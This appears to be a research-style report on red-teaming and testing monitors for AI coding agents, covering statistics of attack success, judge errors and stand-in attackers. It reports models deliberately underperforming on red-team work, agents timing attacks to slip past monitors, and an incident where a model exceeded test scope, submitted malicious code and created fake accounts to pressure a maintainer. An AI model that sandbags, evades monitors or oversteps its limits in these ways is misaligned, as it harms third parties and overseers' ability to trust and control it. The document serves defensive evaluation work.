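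Böhme also estimates the total number of kinds as *S* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *S* is the number found so far and *f*₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. If the second attacker has used 40 techniques, of which 10 appear exactly twice, the estimated total is 40 + 20²/(2 × 10) = 60. About 20 techniques therefore remain to be found, and another 200 successes would be expected to reveal about 13 of them, according to a related formula. A developer can use these estimates to decide whether to pay for more testing.

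The estimator is useful even if every attack fails. A tester can sort the failed attempts by technique and by how the monitor reacted. A success would be a new kind of result, so the next attempt is at most as likely to succeed as it is to produce a new kind. If exactly five kinds appear only once each in 5,000 failed attempts, the estimated upper limit on the chance of success is 5/5,000, or 0.1%, per attempt.

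An attack may combine several techniques, which makes *f*₁/*n* too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the figure can exceed 1, because one input may reveal many new things. They instead count the inputs that reveal at least one thing seen only once. If the 20 techniques seen only once in the example were spread across only eight attacks, the estimate would fall from 10% to 8/200, or 4%. Prompt injections probably need this correction, since Damianakis and Psounis report that the typical hand-written template combines three techniques.

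### When the estimate misleads

The estimator assumes that every find is an independent draw with fixed odds, which is not true of an attacker that learns between attempts. Such an attacker may spend days on one technique, so that *f*₁/*n* falls almost to zero, and then discover an approach that leads to many others.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that use feedback to choose their next inputs. The standard estimators put the risk far too low for these fuzzers, because the chance of finding a given error rises as the fuzzer learns. An engineer who trusted them might stop a search that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Böhme and colleagues developed corrected estimators for fuzzers, but a tester can't assume these will work for a language model in training.

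A simpler precaution is to freeze the attacker's weights and memory, have it write several hundred attacks independently, and apply the estimator to those. The result describes the frozen attacker and doesn't predict what it would find after more training.

The estimator also doesn't measure what a different attacker would find. Böhme gives the example of a phone app with a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find it, even if *f*₁/*n* is zero. Likewise, an attacker that edits only source code will never discover that a monitor ignores configuration files. At best, the estimate applies to an outside attacker with similar or weaker tools and resources.

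The choice of categories also affects the result. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system that attacks AI agents, sorts its attacks into 9 categories of risk and 12 strategies. It covered all of them within its first 500 successes, and the number of successes kept rising as it generated more attacks. Under such a broad classification, the estimated chance of finding a new strategy is zero because every strategy on the list has already appeared. A finer classification of the same attacks might show many types that appear only once. Testers should therefore set their categories before they see the results and publish those categories with the estimate.

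### Where each attacker fails to look

Scripts can be repetitive as well as incomplete. In *OpenRT*, the methods with the least varied prompts mostly used templates or fixed encodings. But anyone can read a script and see what is missing, so its gaps are the easiest to fill.

People can try attacks that aren't on any list, but their briefing and professional habits limit where they look, and they make fewer attempts. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave each method the same number of queries to one model, GPT-OSS-20B. Their automated search found 47 weaknesses, templates found 18, and human experts found 12.

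Giving people and a program the same number of queries favours the program, because people learn more from thinking between attempts than from making many of them. Wei and colleagues also designed their search to cover the same six categories of harm that they used to score it. The result supports using such a search to work through known categories, but it is weak evidence about whether a person or a program would be more likely to discover a new one.

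Learned attackers can try far more combinations than people can, but they may repeat whatever worked first. To reduce this repetition, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders. Another approach is to give the attacker a wide range of skills from the start. Chen and colleagues built a red-teamer with a library of more than 200 attack strategies that can combine several access points in one attack. They found agents particularly vulnerable to these combinations, which a test of one access point at a time would miss. The red-teamer also has a memory and gets feedback on its failures, so its success rates don't isolate the effect of its range of skills.

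Chen and colleagues published only stored attacks that worked on a substitute agent, such as one running on GPT-5.1, within ten rounds of revision. The collection therefore leaves out attacks that GPT-5.1 resists but another model might not.

A tester can also combine the results of several attackers, together called an ensemble. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, compared one specialised search agent with an ensemble of three simpler agents. The specialised agent found five attacks of the same type, and the ensemble found two attacks of different types.

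They then ran up to 100 copies of one agent, which differed only in their random starting points. Twenty copies found four types of attack. Another 80 added no new types, although the total number of attacks rose from 10 to 54. When a filter protected the target, even 100 copies found only one type.

The target was GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, and most of the experiments used a single random starting point. Results varied so much between starting points that the difference between five attacks and two could easily be luck. The lack of new types after 20 copies is stronger evidence, because 80 more copies produced none. This suggests that a tester who can run more attackers should choose ones that differ in method, underlying model or access, since further copies of the same attacker will mostly find the same types of attack.

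To test the coding-agent monitor, a developer could use a stored script, a small expert team and two attackers trained in different ways, and record which techniques each one finds. If the second trained attacker finds 20 techniques and the others had already found 18 of them, together they have probably covered most of what such attackers can do. If the others had found only 5 of the 20, much of the attack space remains unexplored.

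Even then, all the attackers may share an assumption the developer built into the test, such as that each agent acts alone. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another in ways that a single-agent test would not include.

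## Reproducible results and comparable success rates

Suppose a developer reports that an attacker got sabotaged code past the developer's monitor on 4% of tasks. An outsider could check this by replaying the same attacks, rerunning the same attacker from the start, or trying a different attacker to see whether it leads to the same conclusion. The result may pass some of these checks and fail others.

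### Three ways to repeat a test

Scripted attacks are the easiest to replay because they already exist in a fixed form. A tester can also replay attacks from a human red team or a learned attacker, but only if someone saved them. Even then, the target may respond differently from one run to the next. This matters most for attacks with several steps, because a recorded second step may make no sense if the target's response to the first has changed.

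Repeating a search means giving the same attacker the same instructions and budget and letting it look for attacks afresh. A learned attacker can repeat a search, but it will seldom take the same path twice. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated security tester whose customers complained that scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings. A language model makes many choices in each run. If each choice has a probability of at most *κ* of coming out the same way again, two runs with *L* choices will match completely with probability at most *κ*^*L*. For *κ* = 99% and *L* = 500, that bound is 0.7%.

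Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, makes runs more likely to repeat. Noumi and colleagues prefer to replace some of the model's choices with fixed rules. But an attacker with fewer choices explores less, which is partly why they didn't fix the temperature of their own system. They suggest comparing the weaknesses the attacker finds in each run instead of the steps it takes. If it finds 10 weaknesses in one run and 12 in another, and 8 are the same, the overlap is 8 out of 14 distinct weaknesses, or 57%.

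Results can vary widely between runs of the same search. Bhatt and colleagues ran one version of their search agent from five random starting points and got between 0 and 16 findings per run, with a mean of 4.6. Another version had a mean of 1.8. They report that the averages stabilized after three or four runs, but the first version's standard deviation was 6.0, so five runs are too few to say which version is better.

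Nobody can repeat a human red team's search exactly, because the same people will remember what worked and new people will have different skills. The organisers can only repeat the conditions, such as the briefing, access, time and pay. A tester can freeze a trained attacker's weights and repeat its search, but training a new copy from scratch may produce a different attacker. To find out how reliable the training method is, a developer has to repeat the training too.

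Testing with a different attacker is a broader check than repeating the test with the same one. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports tests with three attacker models, each run from several starting points. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers simulated 10,000 reruns by resampling the searches and the test items. They kept the three attackers fixed, so the resulting ranges show how much the results might vary with those attackers, and a fourth attacker's results could fall well outside them.

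| Attacker | Replay the attacks | Repeat the search | Check the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Yes | Yes, if a program generates the attacks | Use a script by another author |
| Human red team | If someone recorded the attacks | Only the conditions | Hire another team |
| Prompted | If someone recorded the attacks | Yes, but the path will vary | Use another model or method |
| Trained | If someone recorded the attacks | Yes, with frozen weights, but the path will vary | Train another attacker differently |

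### Four hundred runs against one target

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how much AI attackers vary when the target stays the same. Erdem ran each of four models 100 times against a server with three deliberately vulnerable services, giving them the same instructions and up to 25 turns per run. A run counted as full exploitation if the model got into all three services. Erdem also recorded the order in which each run moved between stages of the attack, and counted how many different paths each model took.

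| Model | Runs with full exploitation | Different paths in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini succeeded much less often than Gemini but took about twice as many different paths. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both models ran on the same server, with the same temperature and the same limit on visible conversation history. Some of the variety may come from run length, since GPT-4o-mini averaged 24 turns and Gemini 16, and longer runs have more chances to differ. GPT-4o-mini also ran out of turns in 23 of its 44 failures, so it might have done better with a higher turn limit.

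Erdem suggests using Gemini to confirm weaknesses reliably and GPT-4o-mini to look for as many attack paths as possible. That is plausible, but all of GPT-4o-mini's paths led to the same three services. The experiment doesn't show that a more varied attacker would find more weaknesses on a server whose weaknesses weren't already known.

A single run of each model would have been an unreliable way to compare them. At these rates, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini would get the same result 54% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini would look better 8% of the time. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. Even with 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 50% extends about 18 percentage points in each direction.

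Claude's results show how outside events can affect a test. Anthropic's service was overloaded while Erdem was collecting data, and failed calls cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. Claude's success rate on one of the services fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. If a tester had changed a safeguard halfway through, they might have credited the change with the drop. Alternating between the old and new versions would have prevented this. Erdem also mistakenly ran Claude at a higher temperature than the other models, so its number of paths isn't comparable with theirs.

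### What repeated attempts add

If an attack has a 1% chance of success on every task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

But an attack can also have an average success rate of 1% because it always works on 1% of tasks and never works on the rest. In that case, 100 attempts per task succeed on the same tasks as one attempt. A tester who tries each task once can't tell these two situations apart.

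Most attacks probably fall somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each task its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. The average chance is *α*/(*α* + *β*). For a large number of attempts *N* on the same task, the probability of at least one success is about

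1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) / Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. If *α* is 0.1 and *β* is 9.9, the average is again 1%, but most tasks are nearly impossible and a few are much easier. The formula then becomes roughly 1 − 1.25 × *N*^(−0.1). Each tenfold increase in attempts succeeds on only about a fifth of the tasks that are still unbroken. The table compares the three situations, using the exact calculation for the uneven tasks:

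| Attempts per task | 1% chance on every task | Uneven tasks | Always works on 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 37% | 1% |

When success rates vary between tasks, repeated attempts always help less than the simple formula predicts from the average rate. This may be why the success rate of CAISI's attacks rose only from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. To measure the effect of repetition, a tester has to attempt the same tasks repeatedly and record how many attempts succeed on each.

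These records can also show what a smaller budget would have achieved. If a tester made *M* attempts on a task and *k* succeeded, a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one success with probability

1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *M*. With 4 successes in 100 attempts, a budget of 10 would have produced a success 35% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses this calculation but warns that the attempts must be genuinely different. It describes an experiment in which 100 supposed attempts used the same prompt on a target with its temperature at zero, so they were close to being one attempt copied 100 times. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses and dividing by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1. The calculation also doesn't suit an attacker that learns, because its later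 attempts depend on its earlier ones. For such an attacker, the tester should record when each task first fell.

### When no attempt succeeds

A success rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an attack has a probability *p* of success, the chance that it fails in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper limit, we set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

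If the true success rate were higher than 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For a run of *n* failures, the corresponding upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*.

The limit applies only to the attacker the tester ran and to tasks drawn from the same distribution. It also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials were 10 attempts on each of 30 tasks, and the attack either always or never works on a given task. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5%.

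*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports no successes in 140 trials of hand-written injections against browser agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The paper gives an upper limit of 2.6% on the success rate, slightly higher than the method above would give, because it uses a two-sided interval. But when the same models worked as coding agents and loaded files containing malicious instructions, the most successful attacks worked in 40 of 40 trials on Claude and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The 2.6% limit covers only the browser tests, and treating it as a general limit for the models would be badly wrong.

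### Whether two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers can meaningfully compare two success rates if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must estimate its quantity well, which they call measurement validity. A larger sample doesn't help meet either condition, because it only reduces random error.

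A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89% for the first and 31% for the second. The first method generated 392 responses to each request, and its designers judged the most promising one. They judged a single response from the second method. With 392 responses, even a 1% chance of success per response gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap is poor evidence that the first method is better.

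Repeated attempts can make an attack look effective even when the attack itself adds little. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, at a high temperature, and collected 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-percentage-point gap isn't exact, but testers should always include a baseline that makes the same number of attempts without the attack. For the coding-agent monitor, this could mean submitting the sabotaged change repeatedly with no effort to hide it.

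Changing the attack budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared an attack that rewrites requests with one based on a fictional scenario. Against a small open model, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional one on 32%. With at most five responses per request, the rates were 16% and 66%. The second comparison also used only one of the rewriting attack's five starting points, so the response limit may not explain the whole change. They ran each version once on 50 requests. Even so, reporting only one budget would have misled readers about which attack was stronger.

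The goals also have to be valid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, which earlier researchers had used to show that OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's own policy. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and would be fine in two. A test of a monitor would have the same flaw if some of the "sabotaged" changes did no harm, because the monitor would lose marks for correctly letting them through.

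### Errors by the judge

If a judge correctly recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures, the expected success rate is

measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Suppose attacks really succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems. On system A, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly accepts 16% of failures. On system B, these figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the measured rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to show that a judge can make equally safe systems look different even if its overall accuracy is the same on both. If the tester knows *t* and *f* for each system, from a sample that people have checked, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

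true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest relied on earlier work or on whatever their judge counted as harmful.

They then applied eight judges from these papers to the same responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3. A person also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks. These judges disagreed about which model was safer:

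| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the person labelled as successful attacks, mostly responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation classifies only the response, and it flagged many of Llama 3's refusals because they mentioned weapons. It counted 58 successes across both models, fairly close to the person's 48, but only 13 responses were in both sets, so a tester who compared only the totals would have trusted a very inaccurate judge.

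The two models were within one percentage point of each other under the other six judges, and the HarmBench gap was no longer statistically significant once Wan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. The human labels came from one person, and both models are old. Under all eight judges, a second attack's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the first's. The judge therefore matters most when the reported difference is small, as it often is between two good safeguards.

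Even a very large difference in success rates can be wrong if the judge uses an unsuitable definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translated requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that in 31 the target had merely translated the request back into English.

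Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, and an attacker makes 50 failed attempts on a task, there is a 39% chance that the judge will report at least one success. People should therefore check the successes that decide each task's result, as well as a random sample of all the attempts.

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked judges for ten verdicts on each response and counted a jailbreak only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero. They treat the single-verdict rates as inflated, but their stricter rule also misses real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of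 the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more consistent, and their accuracy can be checked against human labels.

### Testing the attacker

Many developers now use automated red-teaming services instead of building an attacker. If a service finds no flaws, the developer needs to know whether it could have found them if they existed. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests these services. It contains 10 existing AI applications, such as a coding agent and an email assistant, with 46 attack scenarios. The team has connected Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam to it.

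Each scenario fixes the application's starting state, the rule that the attacker must get the agent to break, and what the attacker may access. The attacker chooses its own tactics. Afterwards, a program checks the application's records for the harm, such as a customer's data in an outgoing email, regardless of what the attacker reports. Crashes and timeouts count as failed runs, so the agent gets no credit for resisting an attack that never reached it. Testers can reset the application between attacks so that one doesn't affect the next.

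So far, Zhou and colleagues have published only two trials, both with Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent but never got it to reveal a password-like key. In the other, Promptfoo got an office assistant to disclose three confidential facts within five messages. The coding agent ran on a newer model than the assistant, and the applications were very different, so the trials don't show why one attack failed and the other worked. Zhou and colleagues plan to compare the services later.

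A developer could use this design to choose an attacker for testing a monitor. Each candidate would get the same coding tasks, access and budget, and a separate judge would decide which changes were harmful.

### Records that others can check

Nobody can rerun a live attacker exactly, so outsiders have to rely on records of the test. The tester should keep the exact version of each model, the attacker's full instructions, its budget, every attempt with the target's response, and every verdict by the judge. The tester should also record the judge's instructions and the cutoff score for a success. In one of Wan and colleagues' comparisons, moving that cutoff on a five-point scale changed the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

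The logs for *AgentXploit* (2026), an automated system for attacking AI agents, record each action the attacker took, how much text the models processed, and why each run stopped, including whether the attacker gave up or ran out of money. Feffer and colleagues found that wording affects what an AI attacker discovers. They published the full text of their instructions and used mainly models that anyone can download, so other researchers can repeat the search.

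Detailed logs let people correct mistakes. In an early draft, Erdem reported that Claude had refused to attack in 42% of runs. He later found in the logs that every apparent refusal was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. If he had kept only a label for each run, he might not have caught the error. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their argument because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

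Exact model versions matter because companies change their models without warning. Partway through Noumi and colleagues' project, the model that wrote their test attacks began refusing work it had done a week earlier. Their code was the same, but the provider had changed its safety filter. They recommend using a dated version of the model and giving it a short, fixed set of requests before each round of testing. Otherwise, a tester may mistake the attacker model's refusals for an improvement in the safeguard.

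The tester should also report success at several levels of spending. Suppose one attacker breaks 12% of tasks after $100, 20% after $1,000 and 21% after $10,000, while another breaks 2%, 9% and 21%. Their final rates are the same, but the second is still improving quickly and might break many more tasks with a larger budget. The cost of training an attacker should be reported separately, because the developer can spread it over many tests. Several complete runs of each attacker will show whether the difference between their results is larger than chance would produce. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 only three times each.

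### Regression tests and held-out attacks

Once a live attacker finds a weakness, the developer can turn the attack into a regression test, a fixed test that shows whether an old fault has returned. The developer saves the attack with its starting state, goal and judge, then replays it after every change to the safeguard. Pairing each attack with a similar but harmless action is useful because, if the new version blocks both, the developer has probably made the monitor more suspicious without making it better at telling them apart.

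Many attacks work only some of the time. Monteuuis and colleagues give the example of a jailbreak that succeeded in 5 out of 10 attempts. If a developer's fix does nothing, a single replay of such an attack will still fail half the time, and five replays in a row will all fail about 3% of the time. The developer should therefore measure how often the attack works before fixing the weakness, and choose the number of replays accordingly.

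Because developers may fit a safeguard to its regression tests, the tester also has to keep some attacks secret. Holding back whole techniques is best. If an attacker has found 300 wordings of one trick and the tester sets aside a random 60, the safeguard can learn the trick from the other 240 and pass. Even a secret set becomes less useful over time, since developers learn a little about its contents from each score, so the tester can move old attacks into the regression suite and replace them with new ones.

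Results are harder for outsiders to check when researchers keep their attacks secret. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* examined six papers on attacks against computer-using agents. In four of them, the researchers had not released their best attacks, and the main model they had attacked was no longer available. The paper reports that hand-written versions of several published techniques all failed on newer models. Without the original attacks, nobody could tell whether the newer models were safer or the hand-written versions were weaker than the originals.

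Testers can reduce this problem without publishing the attacks. They can give the full set to a trusted outside body and release the result of every attempt with the attack text removed. Before the test, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the held-out set, a short code that would change if anyone altered the attacks. A reviewer who later gets access can then confirm that the developer didn't drop the attacks that succeeded. Reviewers without access can still check the arithmetic, but they have to trust the tester about the quality of the attacks.

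## From a stand-in attacker to the deployed model

A developer can test a monitor with a stand-in attacker, which may be a script, a person or another model. If the stand-in rarely succeeds, the developer infers that the deployed model the monitor will watch would also rarely succeed if it tried.

### Four premises

Let *s* be the stand-in's success rate in the test, and *m* the rate at which the deployed model would succeed in real use if it attacked. The developer measures *s* and wants to conclude that *m* ≤ *s*. Sampling error aside, this follows if the stand-in:

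- is at least as good at attacking the safeguard as the deployed model
- has at least the same knowledge and access
- tries its hardest
- faces tasks like those the deployed model will face

A test gives only a lower bound on what the best allowed attacker could do. Under these premises, the result would be an upper bound on what one particular attacker, the deployed model, could do.

Doubts about the premises soon matter more than the measured rate. If the developer's confidence that all four hold is *q*, the chance that an attack by the deployed model succeeds is at most

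*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*)

With *s* at 1% and *q* at 80%, this limit is 20.8%. Halving *s* lowers it only to 20.4%, while raising *q* to 90% lowers it to 10.9%. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that the deployed model always succeeds if any premise is false. Even so, a developer who has measured a low success rate will usually gain more from checking the premises than from running more trials.

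### Stand-ins that are too weak

A script is limited by its author's skill at the time of writing, so it falls behind as models improve. Prompted attackers have a similar problem. If the company tests a monitor with a copy of its current agent, then upgrades the agent but keeps the same monitor, the first premise may become false.

Human attackers may also be too weak. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system built on its Claude models. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations in a biosecurity test and tied in the other. In an earlier bug bounty on similar safeguards, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight test questions. These results concern outsiders, and an engineer may still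 know a company's code and colleagues better than a model does. But a developer can no longer assume that a good human team is at least as able as the agent.

Two models with equal scores on general tests may also differ in how well they attack. Getting a flaw past a monitor takes skills that science and mathematics exams don't measure, such as guessing what a reviewer will overlook. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained to beat far more capable targets is an extreme case. Willingness to break rules doesn't follow general ability either. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model in one set of its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability increased. UK AISI thinks that how developers train their models has a large effect.

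A tester could measure attacking skill by asking the stand-in and the deployed model to hide flaws in code, then comparing how many of each model's flaws a reviewer finds. But the deployed model might not do its best on that test. Its ordinary work may be better evidence, because the developer has trained it to do that work well. If it writes better code than the stand-in and predicts reviewers' objections more accurately, it would probably also be better at hiding flaws.

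The developer can avoid most of this difficulty by using a second copy of the deployed model as the attacker. The two copies have the same ability, but if the deployed model is misaligned, the attacker is too, and the developer has less reason to trust that it is attacking as well as it can.

### What the deployed model knows and when it acts

A copy of the deployed model also starts with the same general knowledge. But the deployed agent may have spent weeks working with the company's files, seen which changes the monitor blocked, and read notes from other agents. A tester can give this material to the copy and brief a human red team on much of it, but a script written beforehand can't use it.

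Tests that always start with a fresh task can miss behaviour that appears in the middle of one. UK AISI reports that none of the models it tested sabotaged safety research unprompted. When they were given work in which sabotage had already begun, however, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

A deployed agent can also choose when to attack. Suppose a monitor misses half of all attacks on 2% of tasks and catches every attack on the rest. A stand-in that attacks on every task will succeed 1% of the time, but an agent that waits for one of the vulnerable tasks will succeed 50% of the time. UK AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models in an earlier round of tests, but acknowledged that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that acts only when confident of success.

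To allow for this, the tester can have the stand-in estimate its chance of success before each attack, then report its success rate on the tasks it rated highest. If that rate is much higher than the average across all tasks, the average is a poor estimate of how often an agent that can wait for a good opportunity would succeed.

### Attackers that hold back

A script can't deliberately attack less well than it could, and people have little reason to if the organisers pay for results. A model may hold back because its safety training discourages it from attacking, or because it is misaligned and stands to gain if the developer approves a weak monitor. This is already a practical problem, since GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on some of OpenAI's red-teaming work.

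Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research tasks. Open refusals like these are easy to count. A model that accepts the task and deliberately does it badly is a greater problem, because its results look like those of an attacker trying its best against a strong monitor.

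A tester can check whether an attacker model is trying by seeing if it finds weaknesses that people have already exploited. The tester should mix these with unexplored parts of the monitor, so that the model can't easily tell which failures would reveal that it is holding back. Using models from several developers also helps, since they are less likely to hold back in the same places. If a model finds far fewer weaknesses than its general ability suggests, the tester should read its transcripts before attributing any of the shortfall to the monitor.

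Training makes it harder for a model to hold back because it rewards attacks that work. But a model that fails on purpose every time never earns a reward, so it learns nothing, like a weak attacker facing a strong target. The tester can address this by first training the model to imitate successful attacks from another source. If its success rate jumps after only a few examples, it may already have had the skill. A model that held back only its best ideas could still pass all these checks.

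### Stand-ins unlike any deployed model

The more a developer trains a stand-in to attack, the less it may resemble a model that would arise from ordinary training. Test results can still carry over to the deployed model if the stand-in is at least as dangerous. But the stand-in may be too dangerous. If it beats the monitor with a trick that takes thousands of practice attempts to learn, the deployed model may never learn that trick, and the developer may reject a useful monitor. UK AISI describes the next step for its own tests as a search optimised to find failures while staying realistic.

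More worryingly, training or instructions might make the stand-in easier to catch than the deployed model. When a model has been told to attack, its written reasoning may make it obvious that it is attacking. A deployed model might do the same harm while reasoning that its actions are acceptable.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in simulations based on a real incident. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. They also cite Anthropic's conclusion that its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. A monitor might therefore catch every attack by an instructed stand-in and still miss an attack by a model whose reasoning treats the attack as acceptable.

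### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The real incident occurred in July 2026, when the institute was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

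Nobody had told Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer, whom it had described as a "persona" in the exercise. To find out whether this mistake explained its behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation with simulated tools, adding up to 16 clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four clues, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

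Asking a model whether an attack would be wrong is a poor substitute for testing what it does. In this experiment, all seven models except Opus 5.5 attacked at least once after saying that an attack would cause harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason its written reasoning gave when it did not:

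| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

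Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both attacked in 0% of runs, but Opus 5.5 held off mostly because it judged an attack to be wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it saw no practical way to carry one out. OpenAI's next two models attacked in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater ability may be part of the reason. A developer who had used GPT-5.5 as a stand-in for GPT-6 Astra would have had no warning of the increase. The 8% attack rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

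### Why newer Claude models attacked less

Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the three later ones. Anthropic may have trained the later models to respect the limits of a task, or the models may have recognized that the exercise was testing their conduct and behaved well for that reason.

The second explanation is plausible because the later models raised this possibility much more often. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as at least partly a test of alignment 45% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

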